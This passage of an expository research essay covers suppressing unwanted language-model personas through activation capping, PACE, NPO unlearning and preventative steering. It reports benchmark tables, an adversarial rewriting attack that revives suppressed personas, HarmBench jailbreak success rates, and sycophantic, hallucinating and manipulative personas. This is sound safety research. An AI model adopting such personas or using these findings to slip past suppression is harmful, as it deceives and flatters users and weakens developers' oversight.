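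Capping is also imprecise. It acts on distance from the assistant, and the kind sailor is probably far from it, since "pirate" was among the roles least similar to Qwen's ordinary assistant. The courteous manipulator might be closer, because consultants and tutors are near the assistant's end of the axis. In a test with Qwen, activations at that end very rarely led to harmful answers. But a model's position on the axis correlated only moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), so position alone can't identify a harmful character.

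### Whether suppression reaches answers in other words

A persona can express itself in countless ways, and a method may block only the ones it has seen. Li and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem. They call a persona inaccessible if its average strength $E$ stays below a small limit $\varepsilon$ for every instruction $c$ that asks for it and every question $x$ that gives it an opening:

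$$E(c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } c \text{ and } x$$

This is close to a formal version of the persona claim. No one can test every instruction and question, so the benchmark combines a held-out set of 50 questions and five instructions into 250 prompts per persona. An LLM judge gives each answer a level $L$ from 0, no sign of the persona, to 4, dominated by it. The forgetting score is $25(4 - \bar{L})$, where $\bar{L}$ is the average level, so 100 means the judge found no sign of the persona in any answer. A second score measures answer quality.

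The methods in this study retrain the weights instead of acting at decoding time, but the tests would suit either kind. One method, NPO, makes a model less likely to produce a given set of answers. After brief training with NPO on an impolite persona in Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how much of the original answers the model could still reproduce fell by 81%. The forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, meaning the average level fell from 3.8 to 3.7. The model gave new rude answers in place of the old ones.

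Two other methods had far better forgetting scores, 74 and 75, but their answers scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. The judge could assess only 19 of the 250 answers from one model and 3 from the other, because the rest had no interpretable content. Such output might also get an excellent toxicity score, which is one reason studies of decoding-time methods report fluency alongside toxicity.

Li and colleagues' own method, PACE, trains the model so that prompting it for the persona no longer moves its activations in the persona's direction. They also tested it against an attacker, a second language model that rewrote the text around each question five times, each time with access to the earlier replies. The last column uses the strongest expression of the persona among the five attempts.

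| Persona, Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | After PACE | After PACE, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 4 | 100 | 76 |
| Hallucinating | 13 | 94 | 71 |
| Impolite | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Apathetic | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Evil | 64 | 100 | 92 |

Suppression can therefore extend to answers that use new words. The impolite persona was also absent from five-turn conversations and from answers to prompts translated into Chinese, French, Spanish and German. Some of the drop under attack comes from taking the worst of five attempts, and the attack used only 50 of the 250 prompts.

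The impolite persona, the only one of the five defined by the kind of rudeness that Perspective measures, didn't return. The flatterer and the inventor of facts, which can both be courteous, returned most. A team that checked this model only with a toxicity classifier would probably have missed both.

### What else changes when a trait is suppressed

Suppressing a persona can make a model worse in ways that toxicity and trait scores don't measure. After PACE removed the impolite persona, Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell by 10.5 percentage points, and Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell by 13.9. Removing the hallucinating persona lowered Llama's score for answer quality from 65 to 56.

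Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes how often models comply with harmful requests. This method works during training instead of generation. Developers add the persona vector while they train a model on data that shows the trait, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, and then remove the vector. The table compares no steering with the highest strength for the hallucination vector. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model answered.

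| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Hallucination had been between 89% and 100% before steering. Harmful answers became far rarer after steering, but the trait the vector represented remained strong. The sailor and the manipulator only illustrate this pattern, whereas here it was measured. Someone who saw only the attack results for Qwen2.5 7B might report that steering had removed the unwanted persona.

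Training on the hallucination data had already made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and steering may have mostly prevented that damage. Results on other safety tests were less favourable. On XSTest, for example, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe requests however strong the steering was.

With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller, and on each of the three models at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. On Llama, steering reduced sycophancy to 28%, but attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small shifts may be noise. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on models with the vector subtracted during generation, so the side effects of the decoding-time version are still unknown. They are worth checking because steering with other kinds of vectors weakened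 refusals in earlier studies that the paper cites.

### Judges are classifiers too

One objection is that these direct measurements only replace one classifier with another. An LLM judge also scores text, and nobody observes the persona itself. Scores for the same method can differ widely between judges, as they did between an LLM judge and a toxicity classifier for activation steering on Llama. The circularity that critics found in Perspective can also recur. Li and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to select training examples and grade the results, so an error in how it identifies impoliteness could go unnoticed at both stages.

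The objection is right that a judge's verdict needs checking. Jun and colleagues had people evaluate their role-playing results and found the same trend. Activations can also serve as a check, because the position of a model's activations along a persona vector just before it answers predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. This check doesn't work for a method that moves the activations along that vector, just as Perspective couldn't be an independent judge of TIDE.

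But the objection doesn't account for the difference between what the judge and the classifier measure. Li and colleagues' judge received a definition of the persona, a list of things that don't count as signs of it, and the question that the model was answering. It can make mistakes about the courteous manipulator, and a better judge would make fewer. Even a perfect toxicity classifier would correctly give him a low score because his text is not toxic, so improving the classifier would not help it detect him.

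A lower toxicity score is direct evidence of suppression when the unwanted persona is simply an abusive commenter, the kind that appears when a base model continues half of an abusive forum post. Insults and slurs are what make this persona unwanted, so there is no need to infer its aims from its tone. Perspective was trained on comments like these, and DExperts subtracts a model trained on such comments. The score can still mislead if the persona becomes sarcastic instead of disappearing, so someone should read a sample of the continuations, especially those on subjects that previously triggered abuse.
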